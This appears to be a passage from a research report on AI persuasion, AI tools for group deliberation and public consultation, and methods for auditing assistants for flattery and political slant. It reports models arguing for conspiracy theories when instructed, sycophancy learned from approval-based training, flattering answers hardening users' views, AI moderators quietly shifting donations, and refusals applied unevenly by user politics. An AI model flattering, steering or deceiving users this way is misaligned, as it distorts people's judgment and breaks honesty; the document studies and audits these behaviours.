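The other advantage was in what people were willing to post. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they believe, though their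 real posts might differ from imaginary ones.

The advantage was clearest when the AI had to be accurate. Requiring accuracy probably helps most against plainly false theories, because an honest advocate soon runs out of evidence for them. It should help less in politics, where a model can use true claims to build a one-sided case for almost any policy. That may be why allowing models to make things up did not make them more persuasive about politics, whereas forbidding it greatly weakened their case for conspiracy theories.

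AI persuasion therefore favours the truth mainly when the people who build and run the system make it do so. Otherwise, it moves people towards false beliefs about as much as towards true ones on average, at least when they start out unsure. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could convince someone of a theory they firmly rejected.

### Consent and the choice of belief

In the debunking experiments, participants chose the topic, but researchers chose which way to push them. This seems easy to defend when the belief is false and harmful. A doctor who gives a worried parent evidence about vaccines is also trying to change a belief, and the parent can still reject the evidence. The experiments suggest that AI can also change beliefs by supplying facts instead of exploiting fears or loyalties. Vargiu and Nai find it hopeful that people responded best to an AI that was polite and gave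 evidence.

One objection is that somebody has to decide which beliefs are mistaken, and some conspiracies are real. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants discussed conspiracy theories with an AI, including the claim that the Moon landings were faked and the disputed idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The researchers' fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, leaving about 7% in between. A tool that argued confidently against all of them would sometimes move people away from the truth, and people might not notice because they are poor at spotting false claims.

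The choice of targets could also give a few organisations a lot of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest rely on the same company's AI, the company could tilt the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. But they also think AI could let small charities and grassroots campaigns afford a skilled advocate for the first time. Well-funded persuaders, many of them selective or misleading, already try to sway public opinion, so a fair judgment of AI has to compare it with what people would otherwise hear.

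Consent is easier to settle than the choice of targets, because telling people the AI's purpose doesn't seem to make it much less effective. Participants in the 2024 experiments knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers presented it as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, however, the effect was not reliably weaker when people knew the AI's aim in advance, or when the AI was instructed only to inform them. So a designer who wants to correct false beliefs has little reason to hide that aim, and may not need to give the AI a persuasive goal.

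But these participants had already agreed to join a paid study. Outside a study, openly stating the chatbot's purpose might put off the people with the strongest beliefs, and Rabb and colleagues worry that some would see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy. They suggest that being open about its goals and instructions might help. They have also put a debunking chatbot, DebunkBot, on a public website. People who go there have chosen to have their beliefs challenged, which largely resolves the problem of consent, but many of them probably have doubts already.

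### Safeguards that researchers have tested

AI companies' safeguards vary widely in how well they prevent deliberate deception. When instructed to argue for conspiracy theories, standard GPT-4o did so in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88–97% of cases, but GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused outright in 15.6%, and people who talked with it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to current products, but they show that a capable model can resist such instructions and still correct false beliefs well.

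Labelling an AI as an AI helps people decide whether to talk to it, but does little to protect them from being persuaded once they do. Participants in the election experiments knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still did. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite also found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive.

Limits on speed and length are more promising. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI and shortened its replies, its effect on political opinions fell by about 4 points. Honest corrections might lose less of their effect under a mild limit, since halving the length of the AI's replies in *Just the Facts* did not noticeably weaken its corrections. But the two studies used different limits on different topics, and a fair test would apply the same limit to true and false arguments.

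Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require disclosure of what developers trained a model to do, and to limit its use for political outreach. Such rules would be hard to enforce against people who run their own models. In the *Levers* study, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with no need to bypass OpenAI's safeguards.

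## Helping groups deliberate and find common ground

In the persuasion experiments, each person talked alone with an AI that had a side to argue for. A town deciding whether to close its main street to cars has thousands of residents who disagree with each other, and an AI that picked a side would be little help. Instead, it can do one of three jobs:

- It can summarise what many people think. This suits a government that has asked an open question and received more answers than its staff can read.
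- It can draft statements that opposed people can accept. This suits a group that has to act together and needs wording most members will sign.
- It can moderate a live discussion. This suits a meeting where a few people do most of the talking, or where nobody raises an obvious objection.

A tool that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. For example, a good summary includes disagreements that people might try to settle in a joint statement.

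### Drafting a joint statement

The best-known drafting tool is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its makers named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that free and rational discussion leads towards agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups in the UK use it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

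1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from all the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A program counts the predicted rankings like ballots and keeps the winner. The system repeats this until it has several statements to show.
5. The group members rank those statements themselves, and the same counting rule picks a winner.
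6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those.
8. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The counting rule, called the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. Suppose the second model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

| Predicted ranking, from best to worst | People |
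|---|---|
| Lower the age now; try it in local elections first; keep it at 18 | 2 |
| Try it in local elections first; lower the age now; keep it at 18 | 1 |
| Keep it at 18; try it in local elections first; lower the age now | 2 |

If only first choices counted, the local trial would come last. But three of the five people prefer it to lowering the age now, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18, so it wins. The rule also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. This simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the groups' approval of the statements, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

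*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that each election chooses among only 16 drafts, which the system samples from an almost unlimited number of possible statements, and asks whether that is enough. A statement with wider appeal might never be sampled.

### What the trial found

The 2024 experiments, with 5,734 participants in total, are the starting point for research on this kind of tool. They used Chinchilla, a model far weaker than current ones. To compare the AI with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants still preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest win over mediators who were motivated but not professionals.

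The researchers measured agreement by the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a larger gap means less division. A group split four to one has a gap of 60 points, and an evenly split group has none. After deliberation, the gap grew by about eight points on average. In the first of three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A separate sample of 372 people, who only read and rated each other's opinions, did not become less divided.

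However, views also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from private mediation in general, with AI making it faster and cheaper.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Groups again became less divided. The researchers also found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change.

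The developers ran all of these replications themselves. Recruiting participants could also be harder outside the laboratory. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the group that reaches agreement no longer represents the public.

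### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, an open-source program, handles much larger groups by asking less of each person. Participants post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The program then looks for groups of people who vote alike. Suppose six residents vote on four statements:

| Statement | Ann | Bo | Cy | Di | Ed | Flo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the ring road | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
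| Allow taller flats | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charge for parking | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bring a heart specialist to town | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ann, Bo and Cy differ from each other on at most one statement, and so do Di, Ed and Flo. Anyone in the first three differs from anyone in the second three on at least two statements, so Polis would treat them as two groups. Four of the six people support parking charges, but only one of those four is in the first group. The statement about the heart specialist has majority support in both groups, so Polis would present it as common ground. This resembles how Community Notes scores notes, except that Polis shows people the groups as well as the result.

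In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, used Polis to ask what people wanted to see there over the next 25 years. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports that 7,890 residents took part, posting 3,940 ideas and voting more than a million times. Fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's public meetings. Volunteers looked for participants at flea markets, soup kitchens and a basketball game.

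A Google tool called Sensemaker then sorted the ideas into topics and showed how much people agreed on each. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* reports that more than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. One of the most popular was to expand local specialist care so that patients wouldn't have to drive to Nashville. Some of this agreement probably arose because the ideas had no price attached, so people could support both a clinic and a concert venue without having to choose which to fund.

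The county has since asked for federal funding for its riverfront project, which residents had strongly supported but which was already under way. In April 2026, its leaders received Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which sets out nine priorities for the coming decades. Volunteer groups of local leaders drew up the recommendations behind it after reviewing the residents' ideas, so it is hard to tell how much the residents changed the plan.

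### Summarising a public consultation

AI can save work when a government receives too many comments to read, as in the review of water regulation in England and Wales. The Independent Water Commission (2025) asked 73 questions over eight weeks and received 50,114 responses. Its staff used Consult, an AI tool built by the UK government, to help analyse the written answers to its questionnaire. Consult suggests themes, officials edit the list, and Consult then matches each response to the themes. Policy experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

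Sorting the responses took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Commission used the responses in developing its recommendations, and the government decided to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Ministers credit Consult with speeding up that decision. This is evidence that AI made the process faster, but not that the public's answers changed the outcome.

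The government also reports that Consult's theme assignments matched those of at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned themes, gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, Consult was still at least as consistent with the reviewers as they were with each other, scoring 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, compared with 0.74 between the two groups.

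A tool that is accurate on average can still be less accurate for some groups of people. The Department for Transport's similar tool was systematically less accurate at matching themes to responses from certain demographic groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. The department relies on people to review the list of themes, which helps ensure that no major theme is missing but won't correct every wrongly labelled response.

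### How a summary can erase a minority

Suppose 100 residents comment on plans for the main street. Eighty want it free of cars. The other 20 are disabled or care for someone who is, and they need to drive to the clinic there.

| Statement | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant more trees | 76 | 19 | 95% |
| Close the street to all cars | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Let disabled people drive to the clinic | 16 | 20 | 36% |

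A summary that lists everything with at least 80% support would show that residents want trees and a car-free street. Both findings are correct, but a council that read only this summary wouldn't know that anyone had objected, or why.

One test is to ask people on each side how well the summary represents their own opinion, and to report each side's answers separately. If the 80 give it 4.5 out of 5 on average and the 20 give it 1.5, the overall average of 3.9 hides the three-point gap between them. Another test is to delete the 20 comments and run the tool again. If the summary hardly changes, those comments had little or no influence on it.

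*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) applied the first kind of test on a large scale. Its researchers collected 3,000 Americans' opinions on ten questions and had 4,500 other people write their own opinions and then rate AI summaries. They used these ratings to train a judge program, which scored summaries by 18 language models. The models consistently under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions also affected the results. The judge's scores correlated only at about 0.48 with people's ratings, so its exact figures are uncertain, but ordinary language models were even worse judges. A council that runs this test should therefore ask real residents.

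A summary can also present several statements, chosen so that each sizeable group is represented in proportion to its size. With five statements and 100 residents, a group of 20 who agree with each other would be entitled to one statement. *Habermolt* (2026) cites research that gives mathematical guarantees of this kind for opinions people write in their own words.

Publishing the original comments lets outsiders check a summary. Canada's government used four AI models to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy, along with 32 reports from its expert advisers. It published the expert reports in full but not the public's responses, so outsiders can check only how it summarised the experts. Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the official summary turned the experts' blunt warnings about slow government and scarce capital into a list of balanced priorities.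 Geist's comparison relied partly on other AI summaries, so it isn't conclusive, but anyone who doubts it can read the reports.

### Moderating a live discussion

AI moderators have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people in groups of three and gave them five minutes to discuss how to divide money between charities. The researchers donated the $7,200 at stake. AI moderators did not significantly increase agreement, though participants preferred having one.

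The most common reason participants gave was that the moderator made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. The moderators also shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. A satisfaction survey would have missed both problems. The discussions were very short, though, and a moderator might do more good in a long one. The groups also already had a reason to agree, because agreement gave them more say over the final donations.

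AI seems more useful when it has a narrower task. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), small groups spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare while a bot added arguments nobody had raised. This widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew the bot was an AI. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive political chat an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Their positions on policy didn't change, so an AI assistant can improve a discussion without bringing people closer to agreement.

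### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

There is a mathematical argument for trusting agreement. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. With more people, that figure approaches 100%. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure.

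Mediation also makes people's judgments less independent, because everyone reads the same statements. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, like five articles that all rely on the same trial.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts or give participants any information, so the joint statement may repeat mistakes underlying the group's opinions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the system within a larger process that includes expert testimony, which their virtual assembly left out. They measured whether people endorsed the statements but didn't assess the statements' accuracy.

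This matters less for questions about values. If a town is choosing between a park and a car park, agreement may be most of what it needs. But whether the car park would flood is a factual question, which the town should settle with evidence before deliberating.

### Whether mediation flattens disagreement

Some critics think consensus is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may undermine the kind of discussion he wanted. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that such tools turn political conflicts into technical problems.

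Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it for that reason. In their study, minorities made up 29% of groups on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques helped dissenters. Even so, support grew more often for the majority's position (29–32% of rounds) than for the minority's (20–26%). The researchers found no sign that the AI's own slant caused these shifts, but the steering that Parisi and colleagues found is a reason to repeat that check for every new system.

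Another criticism is that people lose something when they deal with a mediator instead of each other. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. In a trial in the London borough of Camden, where 41 residents discussed social care online, the think tank Demos saw some evidence that these relationships matter. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that starting with cameras on helped people get to know each other, and that several participants disliked the audio-only discussions that followed.

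### Who sets the question

Whoever writes the question has a lot of control over what people can agree on. The water review asked people to choose their most important outcome from a list. Of the 361 who chose "other" and explained why, 19% mentioned nationalisation, more than any other theme. In the Habermas Machine experiments, an AI generated the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This was sensible for an experiment, but a government could do the same to avoid an awkward subject.

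Technology companies also influence the agenda. Google's Jigsaw unit approached Warren County's leader with its new tool, according to PBS. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded to involve the public in decisions about AI. It found that they shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and it calls for more forms of participation that start outside the industry.

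Open questions let people raise issues they weren't asked about. In May 2026, California asked all its residents about AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The themes with the most support in the October report were holding AI companies liable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, Newsroom America, 2026). An executive order had already directed state departments to use the findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves them free to ignore inconvenient answers (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, *California wants to hear from you*, 2026).

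### Fake and organised participants

Campaigns by real people can also swamp an open consultation. Four campaigns supplied 48,345 of the water review's responses, or 96%. The Commission added campaign answers to its main analysis only where the questions matched its own, and noted where this greatly increased the numbers. It described the other campaign answers separately, including 970 responses that followed a single template. This let readers see how many people cared about an issue without mistaking a campaign for a cross-section of the public.

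Fake participants are harder to deal with. A language model can write thousands of differently worded comments, so a search for duplicates won't find them. Warren County used anonymous voting so that officials would judge ideas on their merits, but anonymity also makes it harder to spot one person voting many times.

Looking for agreement across groups only partly protects against fake accounts. Suppose 100 fake accounts join 1,000 real residents on Polis and all vote the same way. They make up about 9% of participants, so they would rarely change a simple majority. But if Polis treats them as a separate group, they could reject every statement and leave none that all groups support.

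The most reliable defence is to control who takes part, by checking identities or inviting people at random, though both make participation less open. The Camden trial combined open participation with random selection. More than 1,200 residents answered an open question, and the organisers randomly selected 41 of them, in proportions that reflected the borough's population, for longer discussions. The wider public could comment on the resulting ideas before the smaller group reached its conclusions. A campaign could still flood the open stages, but it would find it much harder to take over the group that made the final recommendations.

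## Auditing everyday assistants for flattery and political slant

A small fault in a general assistant can do more harm than a large one in a specialised tool, because far more people use the assistant. Few people will ever sit in a citizens' assembly or pay for an AI forecast, but hundreds of millions put questions to a general assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 900 million a week by February 2026, counting every use, including programming. About one person in ten now uses chatbots for news. If each of ChatGPT's users asked one question a week, and it shaded 1% of its answers towards what the user already believed, it would give nine million shaded answers a week.

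Users can catch some factual errors by checking a source. Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes the answer less accurate) and political slant are harder to notice, because users don't see what the assistant would have told someone else.

### How training on approval produces flattery

During training, developers have the assistant write several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Developers then train a second model to predict these rankings and adjust the assistant to score well with it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, explains that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so the assistant learns that agreeing earns a higher score, whether or not the user is right.

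In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The update added a training signal based on users' ratings of answers. Combined with other changes, this made the model put too much weight on users' short-term satisfaction, according to Volný's *„No přesně!“ Proč AI nadšeně souhlasí*.

Ordinary models still often agree with users. On one benchmark, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first.

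### What flattery does to people's judgment

The strongest evidence of harm concerns personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves as the person in a story about a conflict and read an AI's response to it. Others asked an AI about conflicts of their own (Scientific American, *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). After a flattering response, people were surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to The Decoder, this happened even when people knew the advice came from an AI or when its tone was neutral and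 machine-like.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, from September 2025, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Before talking with a chatbot, participants said how strongly they held a view, such as support for gun control, and how certain they were. Sycophantic chatbots made participants' political views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. The chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

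However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the political effects came from chatbots told to flatter or challenge users, and that standard models had no effect. They make a similar objection to the experiments on personal conflicts, which compared a flattering AI with a critical one rather than with no AI.

Their own experiment included that comparison. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their leanings, closing about a fifth of the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions.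 Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

This is probably because even a biased list of arguments included some that people hadn't considered. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. The more sycophantic one left the gap between the two groups roughly as it was without AI, so flattery did cancel most of the benefit. An assistant that is given only one side of a quarrel can provide much less new information, which may be why flattery did more harm there.

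These were also single, short conversations. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of a longer exchange, in which a user suggests an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can end up certain of something false. Nobody has shown how often this happens to real users.

Companies may have less reason to increase flattery than people fear, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But companies also don't have much commercial reason to reduce flattery, because Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with a more accurate assistant.

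### Whether newer models flatter less

Newer models aren't reliably better. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 (higher is worse). Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models from eight companies and saw no clear trend over time. Губайловский reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) on a Stanford study that repeated tests for 50 known language-model quirks on 20 newer models. Nearly half had practically disappeared, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger.

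Recent models also differ greatly from each other. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a program play users who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, for example by insisting or by mentioning their distress. They scored whether the assistant gave in or flattered the user, and separately whether it ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings. They tried three sets of instructions:

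| Instructions to the assistant | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The default rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept difficult scenarios. They also tuned the third set of instructions to their own scoring rules. Still, the results suggest that developers could halve sycophancy without retraining a model or making it cold. Since 94% of the failures came after the assistant's first reply, testing only that reply would miss most of them.

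### How testers measure political slant

The simplest method is to give a model a political questionnaire. Timoneda cites a study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of one questionnaire. In another study, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums, so a questionnaire score may be a poor predictor of how a model handles actual policies.

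To test for political slant, developers mostly use paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing sides. OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks its models to argue opposing positions and scores how evenly they treat the two requests and how often they refuse. Anthropic's prompts cover 60 categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

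An AI judge usually scores the answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) gives an example scale, on which 1 means the answer presents only one side and 3 means it is neutral. Refusals get a separate label.

Testers can also ask people on the left and right to rate the same answers, and can report each side's ratings separately. This may reveal loaded wording that an AI judge misses. But people tend to doubt accurate news that goes against their politics, so a low rating from one side doesn't prove that an answer is biased.

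Refusal rates can reveal a slant even when no single answer looks unfair. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and got a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, the model declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered milder criticism of particular doctrines and movements.

Phan and colleagues scored models on many such pairs, including Obama and Reagan, and socialism and capitalism. One score measures whether the framing is equally favourable, and the other whether the answers are helpful. Both are needed because an assistant can do well on framing alone by hedging on everything, or on helpfulness alone by arguing whatever the user wants. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on framing and 76.3% on helpfulness. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Training a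 small open model on about 500 prompts for each goal raised its framing score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, so developers can reduce this kind of slant.

### Why the tests disagree

Timoneda varied the user's political views, rather than the slant of the question as developers' tests do, in 7,500 conversations with six systems. A scripted user revealed these views over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 10 (for abortion, from illegal in all cases to legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without choosing one counted as declining to take a position.

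| System | Declined to take a position on abortion | Average position when it took one, by type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | From 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | From 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | From 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | From 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim for even treatment, but their own tests could not have detected these differences because they use single questions from users without a known identity. The averages for systems that usually declined are based on few answers, so they are less certain than GPT-5.5's.

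All six systems adapted their answers to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza, but most gave everyone the same firm answer on climate change and Nazism. Since the systems can adapt, their restraint on political subjects seems to reflect developers' choices about particular topics.

Tests also disagree because they treat refusals differently. If a tester scores each refusal as a neutral 5, an assistant that never answers gets the same average as one whose answers score 10 for liberal users and 0 for conservative users. Averages can miss changes between versions. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives, yet the average position barely changed. AI judges also differ in how much uneven treatment they count as bias, and how testers construct their prompts can affect the result.

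### Neutrality, accuracy or balance

Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle what an assistant should aim for. One possible aim is neutrality, or taking no position. OpenAI's published rules for its models include the heading "Don't have an agenda", which is reasonable for a company that serves people of every political view. But Timoneda argues that neutrality is itself a position on political speech, because someone has to decide which questions are matters of opinion. Neutrality can also misrepresent the evidence, as it would if an assistant took no position on whether people are warming the climate.

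Accuracy avoids that problem, but evidence alone can't settle what people should value. It can show how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but not whether better pay for other workers is worth the loss.

Balance means treating both sides by the same standard. In Phan and colleagues' analogy, someone who says they hate cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. True counterparts are hard to find, though. Obama and Reagan made different decisions, so a fair account might criticise one more than the other, and a test that rewards equal criticism would penalise that account. In training, Phan and colleagues gave the highest reward for answers midway between a left-wing and a right-wing example. That midpoint depends on the examples developers choose, so it can move without any change in the evidence.

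On factual questions, an assistant should aim for accuracy, including about how uncertain the evidence is. On questions of value, it can set out the main positions fairly and leave the choice to the user. People will still disagree about which questions are factual, but an auditor doesn't need to decide which answer is right to check whether an assistant changes its answer to suit the user.

### An audit with numbers

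An audit can combine these methods with a test of what users learn:

1. Write down the questions, the scoring scale and the acceptable answers before seeing any results.
2. Ask each question as different users, in new conversations, and record refusals separately.
3. Reverse the framing and compare the answers.
4. Compare answers on subjects where the developer has money or a reputation at stake with answers on similar subjects where it doesn't.
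5. Test what people know before and after using the assistant, with a comparison group that uses ordinary search.
6. Repeat the audit whenever the developer releases a new version.

Suppose an auditor asks an imaginary assistant whether the minimum wage should rise, in 100 conversations for each type of user. The auditor scores each answer from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour).

| User | Took a position | Average position when it took one | Average with refusals scored as 5 |
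|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80 of 100 | 8 | 7.4 |
| No stated politics | 20 of 100 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Right-leaning | 40 of 100 | 3 | 4.2 |

The assistant's position differs by five points between left- and right-leaning users, and it refuses right-leaning users three times as often, even though the average of the last column is 5.5, which looks nearly neutral. The 40-percentage-point gap in refusals is very unlikely to be chance, since its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 6 points.

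Next, the auditor asks for 50 speeches in favour of the rise and 50 against. The assistant writes 45 of those in favour and 35 of those against. That gap of 20 percentage points is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is also unlikely to be chance. Reversing the framing can reveal smaller shifts too. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes an informal test in which ChatGPT agreed "with part of that" when a journalist suggested that social media had made people happier, but replied "Broadly, yes" when the journalist suggested the opposite. One pair of answers proves little, because the difference could reflect the evidence or ordinary variation between replies.

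To check for commercial bias, the auditor asks the assistant 40 questions about lawsuits against its developer and 40 about lawsuits against a rival. The assistant is evasive on 12 of the questions about its developer and 4 of those about the rival. The developer's lawsuits might be harder to describe, so the auditor also asks the rival's assistant all 80 questions. If that assistant answers both sets equally well, bias toward the developer becomes the more likely explanation.

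Finally, 400 people judge true and false statements about the minimum wage before and after researching it, half with the assistant and half with web search. Both groups start out believing 60% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones. The gap between the two, called discernment, is 20 points. Afterwards, the search group believes 70% and 30%, a discernment of 40 points. The assistant's users believe 72% and 38%, a discernment of 34 points, so they have learned something, but less than they would have from search.

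The auditor then divides the false statements by whether they suit each person's politics. Among the assistant's users, belief in statements that suit their politics has risen from 40% to 46%, while belief in the others has fallen to 30%. If the search group shows no such split, the assistant's flattery has probably affected what its users believe.

Scripted users make the first four steps easy to repeat, but they are only a rough substitute for real users, whose settings and past conversations may change the answers. An auditor should therefore also test accounts with a history. AI judges need checking too. Timoneda's two judges, from different companies, classified 93.9% of answers the same way, but only 78% of a human coder's scores were within one point of theirs.

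### Three conditions for trust

An audit can show that an assistant is untrustworthy, but passing one isn't enough to earn trust. In a Google DeepMind paper, Marchal and colleagues set three conditions for trust.

The first is demonstrable competence. They want experts to agree on minimum standards for each subject before companies widely release a system for it. The system should be able to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why experts disagree. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as things change. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it should also update what it tells people about the Church's views.

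Falsifiability, the second condition, means that other people can find out whether the system is wrong. It should show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would change its conclusion. An answer about the minimum wage, for example, might include a note that its estimate of job losses would no longer hold if a large new study found none. But a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached the answer. Long explanations can also backfire, because some users ignore them and others trust an answer more just because it comes with one.

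The third condition is epistemically virtuous behaviour, which includes being truthful, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. A sycophantic assistant can be highly competent and still fail this condition, because it changes its answer when the user applies pressure without new evidence.

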